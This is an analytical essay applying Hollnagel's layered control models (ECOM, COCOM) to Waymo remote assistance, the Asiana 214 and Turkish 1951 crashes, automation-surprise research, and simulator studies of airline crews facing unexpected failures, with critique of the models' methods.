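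Waymo's reply gives the most detail. The car's driving system sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Software passes the request to an available agent with the right certification. Answers arrive within seconds on average, and the car keeps driving itself in the meantime. The driving system resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent responds, and it can use or reject any answer it receives. In one of Waymo's examples, the car held back from taking an agent's suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

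The requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. Suggesting a path helps with regulating, and answering a question about the surroundings helps with monitoring.

The staff stay out of tracking because a tracking loop, on ECOM's time scales, takes less than a second. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the median one-way delay between car and agent as about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A round trip therefore takes roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, not counting the time the agent needs to think. Waymo also had too few agents to track every car at once, with about 70 on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars.

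A collision in Santa Monica shows the same division over a few minutes. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked, struck a pupil who was on foot, and stopped almost immediately. The pupil reported minor injuries. A remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The car had to run the fast loops alone, and the agent took part once there was time.

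Waymo has built one tool that brings a person close to tracking. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained human agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the way. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. The low speed makes the delay tolerable, because during a round trip of 0.3 seconds a car moves about 27 centimetres at 2 mph, compared with almost 5 metres at 35 mph. Tesla goes further and lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

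Waymo's agents do not watch the cars continuously, so the car's own monitoring determines when a person gets involved. If the car misreads a scene without detecting any ambiguity, it sends no request. The arrangement therefore protects much less against these errors than against problems in scenes the car detects as ambiguous.

Remote staff can also answer a car's request incorrectly. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while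 the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. There was no crash.

In ECOM's terms, the car's tracking and regulating worked, since it stopped where it should have. The error entered at monitoring, as a false statement about the bus, and passed to the lower layers as a decision to go. Markey's office cites the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified, although the assurance may hold better for some kinds of advice than for others. A car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect, such as a cyclist. When it asks a question because it can't interpret the scene, it has less to check the answer against.

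Markey's office also asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the bus was stopped with its signals on, and a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have changed what the agent saw. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its account in March 2026.

Outsiders don't know how much of a fleet's monitoring and regulating is done by people. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff intervene. Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of its system's performance because the car answers most of them itself. The share of requests in which a person's answer changed what the car did would be more informative, but Waymo withheld that too.

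### Who draws the boundaries between layers?

The main objection to ECOM is that the analyst decides where one layer ends and the next begins. In the 2003 table, regulating lasts up to a minute and monitoring lasts at least ten minutes, so the duration of a four-minute detour around a closed street fits neither layer. Choosing the detour is monitoring by function and each turn is regulating, but another analyst could reasonably treat the whole detour as one manoeuvre.

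Researchers who use the model have divided it differently. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction*, split targeting into two levels, one for the overall goal and one for the values people weigh against each other in pursuing it. For the late driver, this would separate wanting to arrive by 8:45 from deciding how much risk that was worth. They also added a sixth level for recognising what kind of situation one is in. Woltjer and colleagues tried versions with three and five layers on their airline crews before settling on four, and later divided planning into short-term and long-term.

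In a passage of their 2005 book that Woltjer and colleagues quote, Hollnagel and Woods had already conceded that assuming several layers was crucial to the approach but the specific number was not. They insist on several for the reason given in 2003, that people and machines routinely pursue more than one goal at a time. Whether the analyst uses four loops or six depends on which differences matter for the case.

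The reply to the objection is that the layers are functions, things the joint system has to do. Hollnagel (2006) argued in *A function-centred approach to joint driver-vehicle system design* that designers should start from functions because a design centred on either the technology or the human sets one part of the system against the other. On this view, a boundary is good if it helps show who or what performs a function and how a disturbance spreads. The boundary also has to fit the domain, and Woltjer and colleagues stress that drawing it well takes considerable knowledge of the work.

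This is a fair defence of a descriptive model, but the results of two studies that divide the layers differently cannot be compared directly. A finding that control failed in monitoring also means little until the analyst has defined monitoring for that kind of work. Hollnagel and colleagues put traffic signs and warnings under monitoring, so the question about the school bus belongs there, but an analyst using Michon's levels might well have put it under manoeuvring.

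## Asiana Flight 214 and confusion about automation modes

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, and 49 people suffered serious injuries. For more than a minute before impact, a cockpit control panel had shown a target speed that neither the automation nor any of the pilots was holding.

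The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) lists four parts of the probable cause: the crew mismanaged the descent, the pilot flying unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, the crew monitored the airspeed inadequately, and they abandoned the landing too late. The unintended switch-off is a case of mode confusion, in which an operator believes an automated system is in one mode when it is in another. The investigators did not use Hollnagel's models, so assigning the events to ECOM's layers is an interpretation.

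### Autopilot, autothrottle and flight modes

Increasing an airliner's thrust or lowering its nose speeds it up, so two machines can control its speed. The autopilot tilts the nose by moving the elevator, a control surface on the tail, and the autothrottle moves the thrust levers. Pilots enter targets such as a speed and an altitude on a panel, and the flight mode determines which of these targets each machine follows, and how.

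Three of the 777's autothrottle modes matter here:

- In speed mode, the autothrottle moves the levers to keep the selected speed.
- In thrust mode, it sets the thrust needed for a climb or descent, while the autopilot controls the speed with the elevator.
- In hold mode, its motors have no power and the levers stay where they are.

The name "hold" is misleading because it suggests that the autothrottle is holding the speed. The mode is normal in a long descent, when the engines idle and the autopilot controls the speed. Flight 214 was descending this way six minutes before the crash. Later, the display showed the same word when nothing was controlling the speed, because the autopilot was off.

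### The last 84 seconds

Three pilots were in the cockpit for the landing. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that the pilot flying was an experienced captain in training on the 777, with 33.5 hours on the type. The pilot monitoring was in command and was working as an instructor for the first time. A relief first officer watched from a third seat. The weather was clear, but the radio beam that normally marks the descent path to the runway was out of service. The trainee had used this kind of guidance on all his earlier 777 approaches with passengers.

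The descent began to go wrong about four minutes before impact, when air traffic control asked for 180 knots (333 km/h) and the pilot flying selected that speed. The autopilot was controlling speed with the elevator, so it raised the nose to slow down, and the descent became too shallow. Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was about 400 feet (120 metres) too high and had to lose height and speed at the same time. The pilot flying had also just set the selected altitude to 3,000 feet in case of a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away.

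The table follows the investigators' second-by-second account, which Albright reprints at length. Heights are above sea level down to 1,300 feet and above the surface after that.

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 1,550 | 172 | The automation enters "flight level change" mode. The selected altitude is above the aircraft, so the automation starts a climb. |
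| 81 to 77 | 1,500 at the start | 169 at the start | The pilot flying disconnects the autopilot and pulls the thrust levers to idle. The autothrottle changes to hold mode. |
| 72 | 1,300 | 165 | He selects a target speed of 137 knots. |
| 55 | 1,000 | 151 | The aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet a minute. |
| 35 | 500 | 137 | The speed is on target, with the levers still at idle. |
| 27 | about 340 | 132 | The speed falls below the reference speed for landing. |
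| 19 | 219 | 122 | The guidance lights beside the runway all turn red, meaning far too low. |
| 11 | 124 | 114 | A caution alert sounds. |
| 7 | about 90 | under 114 | The instructor pushes the levers forward. |
| 3 | 39 | 103 | The stall warning shakes the control column. A second later, the instructor calls for a go-around. |
| 0 | – | 106 | The aircraft strikes the seawall. |

The pilot flying told investigators that he had considered pressing the flight level change button to descend faster but could not remember whether he had. William Bramble, an NTSB human-performance investigator, told AeroSafety World that the pilot had apparently forgotten selecting 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier.

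### A speed target without a tracking loop

Selecting 137 knots was a regulating decision, and keeping the aircraft at that speed was a tracking task. The crew thought the autothrottle was doing this task. According to MPR News' *NTSB* (2013), the instructor said he had believed it was set for 137 knots. But no loop tracked the speed for the 70 seconds between the levers reaching idle and the instructor pushing them forward.

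This probably made little difference for the first 42 of those seconds, because the aircraft was flying faster than 137 knots and an autothrottle in speed mode would also have kept the thrust low. The missing loop affected the speed only below about 500 feet, when the thrust should have risen but did not.

Another tracking loop then made matters worse. The pilot flying was running the descent-path loop by hand and assumed that a machine was running the speed loop. When he saw the aircraft getting low, he raised the nose from about 2 degrees to 7, and finally to 12. Without extra thrust, this slowed the aircraft.

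The climb that started the sequence came from a mix-up between plans. The 3,000-foot setting was part of a plan for a possible go-around, and in ECOM such a plan is a product of monitoring. But the panel has only one selected altitude, and flight level change mode used it as the current target. The cruise control has the same weakness when it speeds up towards a setting its driver no longer wants.

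### What the crew could have noticed

The first clue was on each pilot's main screen, where a row of words at the top shows the active modes. When the autothrottle changed to hold, a green box surrounded the new word for ten seconds. None of the three pilots remembered seeing the changes. The pilot flying had not called out his mode selection, although the airline's procedures required it, and the instructor was busy with the flaps. Even a pilot who read the word "hold" would have had to combine it with the fact that the autopilot was off to conclude that nothing was controlling the speed.

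The crew came close to restoring speed control by accident. Each pilot's screen can also show guidance bars from a flight director, which indicate where to point the nose. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of turning both flight directors off on a visual approach, then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. If both had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have returned to speed mode and kept 137 knots. But the instructor switched off only the trainee's. The instructor's screen still showed how to hold 137 knots with the nose, but the trainee, who was flying, no longer had that guidance.

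Lacagnina notes that the good indications at 500 feet were deceptive. The speed was exactly right and the guidance lights showed the aircraft only slightly high, but it was becoming too slow and too low. Other instruments showed the engines turning at 24 percent instead of about 56, and the aircraft descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of the about 700 needed to stay on the path. Asiana's rules required a go-around for either reading.

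That rule is a limit set at the targeting layer, and crews seldom obey it. The NTSB cites industry statistics showing that about 97 percent of unstable approaches continue to a landing. Even if the monitoring pilot had recognised the problem at 500 feet, the crew would still have had to go around, which most crews in that position do not do.

COCOM compares the time needed with the time available, and the time available to the crew depended on which clue they noticed. Tests indicated that a go-around begun 11 seconds before impact would probably have avoided the crash. Noticing the hold mode at once would have left 66 seconds to understand the problem, choose a response and carry it out, and noticing the thrust at 500 feet would have left 24. The instructor recalled first seeing the low speed at about 200 feet, which left 7 seconds, but he took about 11.

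An ambiguous remark used up some of those 11 seconds. The instructor said "it's low", and the pilot flying, who still trusted the autothrottle, apparently thought he meant the flight path and pulled the nose up further. The caution alert sounded when no time was left, because its designers had intended it to prevent stalls in cruise, where a crew has far more height to recover.

### Sarter and Woods on automation surprises

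Pilots had been misunderstanding automation modes for decades. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) reported three studies of pilots learning or flying the Boeing 737-300. Sarter and Woods looked for automation surprises, in which automation behaves in a way its operator did not expect.

They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 percent said it had modes or features they did not understand. The pilots also described incidents, and in 28 of these reports the surprise was a mode change that nobody had commanded. Typically, a pilot had selected a rate of climb or descent that pushed the airspeed outside its permitted range, and the automation switched to another mode to correct it. The low response rate makes the percentages unreliable as estimates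 for all pilots, but the incidents show which features caused trouble.

Next, Sarter watched ten crews training for the aircraft. They soon mastered routine tasks, but in the last sessions they still had difficulty following uncommanded mode changes.

The third study was a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen of the 20 participants had flown the aircraft on regular services, and six were finishing their training. Sarter and Woods built in tasks that would expose gaps in the pilots' understanding:

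- Before takeoff, they asked how each pilot would abort at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 described a procedure that left out this step.
- Only five pilots named both of the main autothrottle indications that they should expect to see during takeoff.
- Only three knew all the ways to leave the automatic approach mode, which a pilot might have to do quickly to avoid another aircraft.
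- When the descent guidance failed, its symbols disappeared from a display that the pilots were looking at. Some took several minutes to notice.

The sample was small, and the pilots only described how they would abort a takeoff, so the study does not show how often they would get it wrong in practice. They overlooked that the autothrottle would move the levers again after a person had pulled them back. The Asiana pilot made the opposite mistake, expecting the autothrottle to move the levers again when it would not. Whether it does so depends on the mode, so neither assumption is safe as a general rule.

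Sarter and Woods thought the older idea of mode error was too narrow for cockpit automation. On a simple device, such as a word processor, a person makes a mode error by pressing a key that does something different in the current mode. The mode changes only when the user changes it. Cockpit automation can also change mode when the aircraft reaches a target or a safety limit, and one input can have different effects at different moments. Before an airliner crashed at Bangalore in 1990, a pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. At that moment, the selection also activated a descent mode that left the engines at idle, and the crew discovered this ten seconds before impact.

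Indirect mode changes are hard to catch because pilots check the mode display when they expect a change rather than watching it continuously. A pilot who doesn't know that pulling back the levers can end speed control has no reason to check the display after doing so, and weak feedback does little to draw attention to the change. If no harm follows, the pilot also gets no evidence of the misunderstanding.

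The problem has persisted beyond that generation of aircraft. Sarter later reviewed twenty years of research in *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks* and again named poor feedback and inadequate mental models among the main contributors. Woltjer and colleagues, who gave crews unexpected failures in a simulator study, list Air France 447 and Turkish Airlines 1951 among the accidents that show the problem persists.

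### Turkish Airlines Flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed on approach to Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine people. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that a faulty instrument on the left side was giving the aircraft's height as minus 8 feet. The autothrottle reduced thrust, as it would just before touchdown. Meanwhile, the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the descent path. According to a timeline in AeroSafety World (2010), the speed fell below 144 knots at 750 feet, and the stall warning began 24 seconds later.

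On the Turkish flight, as at San Francisco, thrust stayed at idle while another loop held the flight path and let the speed fall. But the Asiana pilot had ended the speed tracking himself, and the display had shown the new mode. On the Turkish flight, a false height reading caused the change. Dekker (2023) points out that no autothrottle indication was unique to the landing mode, and no warning alerted the crew that the height reading had failed. The first officer's display showed the correct height, and according to a text from the Dutch report in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the crew could not have known that the autothrottle was using the faulty reading.

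Better training on modes might well have saved the Asiana flight, but it would have helped the Turkish crew much less. Checking the airspeed could have exposed both failures, whichever mode the automation was in. On both flights, a pilot in training was flying and a third pilot was in the cockpit, but the extra person did not guarantee that anyone would check in time.

### How the layered reading compares with the investigation

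The investigators considered the early descent important as well as the mode error. Test pilots from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried the approach in a simulator from the point where Flight 214 had been 400 feet too high. They could not stabilise it by 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's limits on descent rate. When they started from the correct height at the same speed, they succeeded consistently. The crew had therefore made a stable landing almost impossible by the time they were 400 feet too high, and the extra work left them less attention for the modes.

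ECOM can describe this as poor monitoring of the flight path, which led to hurried regulating. It mainly adds a distinction between having a target and having a control loop that pursues it. The panel displayed 137 knots whether or not anything was controlling the speed. A designer or instructor could go through every value on such a panel and ask who or what holds the aircraft to it in each mode, and how the crew would find out if nothing did. The NTSB's finding on flight directors supports this distinction, since one switch determined whether the target had a loop.

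The investigators needed interviews to learn why the pilot flying expected the autothrottle to take over again, because the layers do not explain it. He believed the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed while it was on, and would add thrust at minimum speed, much like a protection on the Airbus he had flown before. He also admitted he was not confident in his understanding. Some of Asiana's instructors gave wrong answers about the system too. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member, added in a separate statement that an FAA test pilot with 500 hours in the 777 had been alarmed by the same behaviour in a Boeing 787 in 2010. Boeing then clarified the 787's manuals but not the 777's.

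Asiana used this history to argue that the design was at fault. According to KQED, the airline accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed, but said the autothrottle should have maintained it even in hold mode. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014), however, noted that 777s had used automatic throttles for 18 years. A long record without such a crash is some evidence that crews usually cope, but weaker evidence that they understand the system, because few approaches combine these conditions and a pilot can hold a false belief for years without testing it.

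The NTSB primarily blamed the crew's handling and cited the system's complexity and its poor description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training as contributing factors. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to the FAA called for better 777 training, a review of how the aircraft controls airspeed, and requirements for low-energy alerts suited to the phase of flight. A diagram of the control loops shows that the speed loop was missing, but not how to divide responsibility between the pilot who disabled it and the design that let him do so unknowingly.

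The layered reading also leaves out the crew's condition and relationships. The investigators found that the crew was tired, and that confusion about roles probably weakened communication between the trainee, who was himself a captain, and the instructor, who was on his first flight in that job. The pilot flying recalled thinking that if the guidance lights turned all red, he would fail his flight and be embarrassed, so he raised the nose to prevent that. Such a goal fits in ECOM's targeting layer, but an analyst with only the flight data would have seen only the nose move.

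## Measuring modes and layers in airline crews facing surprises

An accident such as Flight 214 involves a single crew, but a simulator lets an analyst give many crews the same faults and compare how they cope. Woltjer and colleagues did this with professional airline crews and coded their behaviour with both COCOM and ECOM. As far as they know, nobody had applied ECOM to a cockpit on this scale before.

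Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) chose to study unexpected events because routine training may not prepare pilots for them. In *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, they define a surprise as a mismatch between what a pilot observes and what the pilot expects, and call the search for a new explanation re-framing. They cite an experiment in which pilots dealt quickly with abnormal events in a familiar training scenario but failed to recognise similar events in a different context.

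### Two flights with built-in surprises

The flights took place at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre as part of Man4Gen, a European research project that ran from 2012 to 2015. *Experimental Investigation of Flight Crew Strategies in Handling Unexpected Events* (Field, Woltjer and colleagues, 2015) is an early account of the first experiment. As far as possible, each crew was a captain and a first officer from the same airline.

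Twelve crews flew a simulated Boeing 747-400 at the end of a long-haul flight. Poor visibility and a strengthening, shifting wind on the final approach forced every crew to go around. During the go-around, the autopilot stopped following the selected heading. Then the aircraft hit birds. Engine 1 failed, and engines 3 and 4 kept surging and stalling until the crew reduced their thrust. Each crew could return for a quick landing, or first stabilise the aircraft and work out what was wrong.

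Ten crews flew a simulated Airbus A330 out of Amsterdam. About nine minutes after takeoff, the oil temperature of engine 2 began to flash on a display. If the crew did nothing for two minutes, a warning to shut the engine down appeared. Lightning then struck the aircraft, causing a fault in the thrust lever for engine 1 and damaging the autothrust, which is Airbus's name for the autothrottle. After that, the autothrust worked only in modes that keep the thrust constant while the nose angle controls the speed. In speed mode, it switched off or did not engage. The scenario's designers invented this fault, so no manual described it.

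The A330 crews also had to choose an airport. Amsterdam was more convenient for the airline, but a line of thunderstorms with strong crosswinds was moving towards it and would probably close it soon. The weather was better at the alternatives, which included Brussels.

Rankin, Ekström and colleagues (2015) warn in *Final report of research methods and results* that the results of the two experiments cannot be compared, because the scenarios raised different problems and the analysts looked at different things. A difference between the 747 and A330 crews is therefore not evidence about the two aircraft.

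### From video to layers and modes

The analysis had five steps:

1. The researchers transcribed what the crews said and did from video and audio recordings. For the A330 flights they used ELAN, a program that records when each utterance begins and ends.
2. Three raters studied the recordings of two crews and listed the activities that belong to each ECOM layer in an airliner.
3. They applied the list to the other crews and extended it until everybody agreed on the classification.
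4. Two of the three raters assigned control modes to phases of the 747 flights. They judged how much time the crew seemed to think it had, how it evaluated outcomes and how it chose its actions.
5. The researchers compared the results with scores from three industry experts, who had marked each item on a list of desirable actions and decisions as done or not done.

For the A330 flights, they renamed targeting "goal setting" and monitoring "planning" to match aviation terminology. They also sorted the activities into twelve general types.

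An invented exchange between an A330 captain and first officer shows how the coding works. The table uses Hollnagel's names for the layers.

| Event | Layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The first officer watches the oil temperature of engine 2 rise. | Tracking | Watching a sensor value |
| The captain tells the first officer to set engine 2 to idle. | Regulating | Giving a crew member an action to carry out |
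| The first officer pulls the lever back. | Tracking | Operating a control |
| The captain asks air traffic control for the weather at Brussels. | Monitoring | Gathering information for a plan |
| The captain says that Amsterdam may close before they get there, and chooses Brussels. | Targeting | Choosing a destination |
| The first officer asks for a heading towards Brussels. | Monitoring | Planning the route |
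| The first officer enters the heading on the autopilot panel. | Regulating | Setting a target value |
| The autopilot turns the aircraft. | Tracking | Carrying out the action |

A rater would probably put this crew in tactical control, because the captain took time to get information and based the decision on a prediction. If the captain had turned back to Amsterdam out of habit because it was the home base, without asking about the weather, the rating might have been opportunistic.

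Only small differences in behavior separate some of the layers. Under the 747 scheme, a pilot who silently watches a value is tracking, but one who calls it out is regulating.

The captain's question about Brussels also counts three times. It is an activity in the monitoring layer, evidence for a higher control mode, and an instance of collecting the weather at nearby airports, which was on the experts' list for this scenario. Some of the agreement between the models and the experts therefore comes from counting the same behavior in both.

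Woltjer and colleagues report that the raters reached full consensus on the layers. The definitions were therefore clear enough for three people to settle their differences, but a new rater working alone might still code a flight differently. Unlike Stanton's gas-network study, the airline study gives no figure for agreement between independent coders on either layers or modes. The same two people coded both, so a crew that impressed them in one coding could easily have benefited in the other.

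### Nine crews after the bird strike

Woltjer and colleagues selected nine of the twelve 747 crews because analysing all of them in full would have taken too long. Five came from around the lower end of the experts' scores and four from around the higher end. They rated each crew twice, once for managing the damaged engines and once for flying the second approach. The experts' list had seven items for the engines, such as pulling back the levers of the surging engines, and eight for the approach, such as asking about the weather and available runways. The table converts the published percentages back into numbers of items.

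| Crew | Mode, engines | Items done (of 7) | Mode, second approach | Items done (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tactical | 4 | Tactical | 5 |
| 2 | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 2 | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 5 |
| 4 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 3 | Opportunistic, partly scrambled | 0 |
| 5 | Between scrambled and opportunistic | 2 | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 3 |
| 6 | Between tactical and strategic | 5 | Between strategic and tactical | 6 |
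| 8 | Opportunistic | 4 | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 4 |
| 10 | Strategic, partly tactical | 4 | Strategic, then tactical | 6 |
| 11 | Opportunistic | 2 | Tactical, then strategic | 6 |
| 12 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 1 | Scrambled, partly opportunistic | 1 |

Crews in higher modes generally completed more of the items the experts wanted. With the engines, the three crews rated mainly tactical or strategic completed 62 percent of the items on average, compared with 33 percent for the other six. On the approach, the six crews in the higher modes averaged 63 percent, and the other three averaged 25 percent.

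There were exceptions. Crew 8 managed its engines opportunistically and completed as many items as crew 10, which was mostly in strategic control. Crew 2 was opportunistic on the approach but did better than crews 5 and 8, which were mainly tactical. Woltjer and colleagues expected some mismatches, partly because every item counted equally, regardless of importance. There were also so few items that completing one more or one fewer can change a crew's rank.

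The pattern is probably weaker than it looks, because the study left out crews with middling scores, who were the most likely to blur it. The paper describes the experts' scoring and the coding as independent, but the study used the scores to pick the crews, and the paper does not report whether the people coding the modes knew the scores.

They plotted the modes as numbers from 1 to 4 but ran no statistical test, because neither the modes nor the expert scores form a scale with equal steps. A rank correlation does not need equal steps, but it would have been hard to interpret for nine crews chosen in this way.

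The individual descriptions are more informative than the averages. Crew 11's discussion of the engines was disorganised, and the raters judged the crew to be in opportunistic control. On the approach, the same crew gained time, looked further ahead and moved from tactical to strategic control. The two activities largely overlapped, so a crew can apparently be in different modes for different tasks at about the same time. A single rating for the whole joint system would have hidden this, along with differences between the two pilots, who in the debriefings often disagreed about risks and priorities.

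The crews' own actions partly determined how much time they had. Crew 10 created enough time to run its procedures and evaluate the results. Crew 12 had just enough time to deal with the engines while flying parallel to the runway, but then turned towards the airport early and ran short of time, partly because of poor control.

In the crews that did well, activity kept moving between the layers. A checklist or procedure typically prompted an activity at the monitoring layer. The pilots then discussed it at the regulating layer, carried it out at the regulating or tracking layer, and used the result to revise the plan if necessary. In other crews, this movement stalled. Crew 5 discussed its engines at length without deciding what state they were in, and then had too little time to act. Crew 12 went straight to action and evaluated little. Crew 4 concentrated on landing, hardly discussed the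 second approach and completed none of the eight items.

The autopilot fault did not separate good crews from bad ones. Most crews spotted it fairly quickly, and three never met it in the same form because they had already switched the autopilot off. One of these, crew 6, later switched the autopilot back on to reduce the workload and checked that it worked. Crew 10, among the strongest performers, and crew 12, among the weakest, both disconnected the autopilot after the fault and never reconsidered.

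### Brussels or Amsterdam

Woltjer and colleagues used data from ten A330 crews, but their tables list only nine. Crew 105 is missing, and they don't explain why. Four of the nine crews landed at Brussels and four at Amsterdam. The ninth, crew 104, tried twice to land at Amsterdam and then went to Brussels.

The number of coded activities varied widely between flights. Crew 106 had 28 and crew 104 had 200. To compare crews at similar moments, the researchers looked at the first five minutes after each crew decided to cancel its flight and the last five before it decided where to land. "Planning" in the table covers activities in the top two layers that involved some kind of planning. The remaining activities were direct actions, such as lowering the landing gear. The counts are calculated from the published totals and percentages.

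| Period | Crews landing at Brussels | Crews landing at Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| First five minutes | 76% planning (13 of 17 activities) | 52% planning (14 of 27) |
| Last five minutes | 88% planning (23 of 26 activities) | 62% planning (29 of 47) |
| Between these periods | 23 planning activities | 90 planning activities |

In the first five minutes, the two groups made almost the same number of plans, but the Brussels crews had a higher share of planning because they took fewer actions. The counts give a brief remark the same weight as a long discussion, so they do not show how much time the crews spent planning. The table also groups crews by destination without making clear where crew 104 belongs, which could matter a good deal because that crew alone had 93 activities in the monitoring layer.

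What the crews planned for probably mattered more than how much they planned. The Brussels crews gathered information early about what would affect the rest of the flight, such as the weather at other airports. Some of the other crews got stuck on short-term planning. They dealt with the engines, the descent and the nearby weather, and discussed where to land only when they were close to Amsterdam. The rest chose Amsterdam quickly, with little information and without considering an alternative.

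Rankin and colleagues found support for this in the debriefings. Most of the crews that landed at Amsterdam said the bad weather on arrival had surprised them. The crews stuck on short-term plans also felt short of time towards the end, while those with a fuller picture of their options did not.

The experts' scores appear to confirm the difference, but the anticipation score is partly circular because one of its six items was avoiding a landing at Amsterdam. The four crews that went straight to Brussels completed between four and six of the items, and the other five crews completed two or three. Without the Amsterdam item, the Brussels crews score between three and five and the others still score two or three, so the groups differ less and crew 102 from the Brussels group ties with crew 109 from the Amsterdam group.

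Woltjer and colleagues also report that higher-scoring crews did more targeting and less regulating relative to their planning. The six anticipation items support the claim about targeting better than the claim about regulating. The four Brussels crews had about 22 targeting activities for every 100 in the monitoring layer, compared with 13 for the other five crews. But crew 107, which landed at Amsterdam and completed only two of the six items, had the lowest ratio of regulating to planning.

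The researchers changed the coding scheme during the analysis, dividing planning into short-term and long-term because the original layers did not distinguish the groups very well. Graphs of the new categories showed no clear pattern either, and the researchers identified the strategies described above only after looking more closely at how each crew reached its decision. This is a reasonable way to explore a small set of complicated flights, but a scheme adjusted until it separates two groups will tend to separate them better than it separates new ones. To find out how well the scheme works, someone would have to fix it in advance and apply it to other crews.

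### The Joint Control Framework

The layer counts do not distinguish noticing something from deciding about it, or the pilots' activities from the automation's. Lundberg and Johansson designed their Joint Control Framework to record these differences over time. The analyst lists the processes and the people or machines that control them, identifies the levels on which each can work, and then draws a chart called the Score.

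The Score is laid out like written music, with six parallel lines, one for each of the framework's levels of control. The lowest line is for physical objects. The analyst marks three kinds of point on the lines in order of time: perception points, where the operator can receive information; decision points, where the operator can choose what to do; and action points, where the operator can affect the process.

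Lundberg and Johansson show this with an air traffic controller who clears an aircraft to land. The controller reads the aircraft's position and call sign from the radar, checks the wind and looks along the runway. These perception points lie on the bottom line because they concern particular objects and readings. Decisions such as whether the aircraft is ready to land and whether the wind suits the plan lie higher up, and to make them the controller has to interpret the details the equipment supplies.

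Their second example is a prototype for managing drones over a city. A heat map shows the operator how congested the airspace is, and the operator can set a limit on congestion directly. This adjustment is easy because the information, the decision and the action are on the same line. The software then blocks some drones from taking off. To check or overrule a choice they doubt, the operator has to go down to the level of single drones.

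Operators with little automation, then, have difficulty inferring the overall state from details, while those with a lot of automation have difficulty finding out which details lie behind the overall state. The supervisor of an AI agent is more likely to have the second difficulty. A coding agent's usage log can record when the agent acted, but it may not record what the supervisor had noticed by then.

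Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains*, applied a simplified version of the framework to air, ship and rail traffic. They worked with operators to model one challenging situation in each. In all three, operators sometimes concentrated on a particular developing problem, a kind of work between watching the traffic as a whole and handling one vehicle. Operators in all three domains had difficulty moving between general watching and this closer work. The A330 crews that concentrated on their engines and lost sight of the choice of airport seem to have had similar trouble.

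The evidence for the framework is thin. Lundberg and Johansson had not used it in a complete design project when they introduced it, or measured how much effort it takes compared with other methods. They expected long episodes to need software support. A Score also depends on the analyst's judgement about which line a decision belongs on, so different analysts might not agree, as with ECOM.

### Do control modes only rename behaviour?

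In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) criticized their own field in terms that can also be applied to Hollnagel's models. Their example was the idea that reliable automation makes people complacent. They argued that concepts like this replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into measurable parts, that they cannot be proved wrong, and that people readily extend them to situations they were never meant for. They proposed that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to the characteristics of performance.

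A related complaint is that such explanations are circular. Dekker (2015) recalls John Flach's warning about this in *The danger of losing situation awareness*. An investigator might say that a crew missed an alert because it had lost situation awareness, meaning its grasp of what was going on. If the only evidence for the loss is that the crew missed the alert, the explanation adds nothing. Other researchers defend the concept and point to the many experiments that measure it. Rankin and colleagues prefer to ask what the pilots were attending to and why it seemed most important to them at the time.

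Control modes can lead to the same circular reasoning. The raters put crew 12 in scrambled control on the approach because it hardly evaluated anything and acted from habit, so it would explain nothing to add that the crew evaluated so little because its control was scrambled. Woltjer and colleagues come close to this when they say that the modes help explain performance, because the evidence for the modes overlaps so much with the experts' lists.

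COCOM's modes are still easier to measure than complacency. COCOM breaks each mode into several parameters, and raters can at least partly observe how a crew evaluates outcomes and chooses actions. However, how much time a crew believes it has is a state of mind, so the raters had to infer it from video.

COCOM also makes falsifiable claims. Teams in the gas-network experiment could have jumped freely between modes, but they rarely did. The airline study was a much weaker test of the model, because it attributed mismatches between modes and scores to the simplicity of the scoring and did not specify in advance how many mismatches would count against the model.

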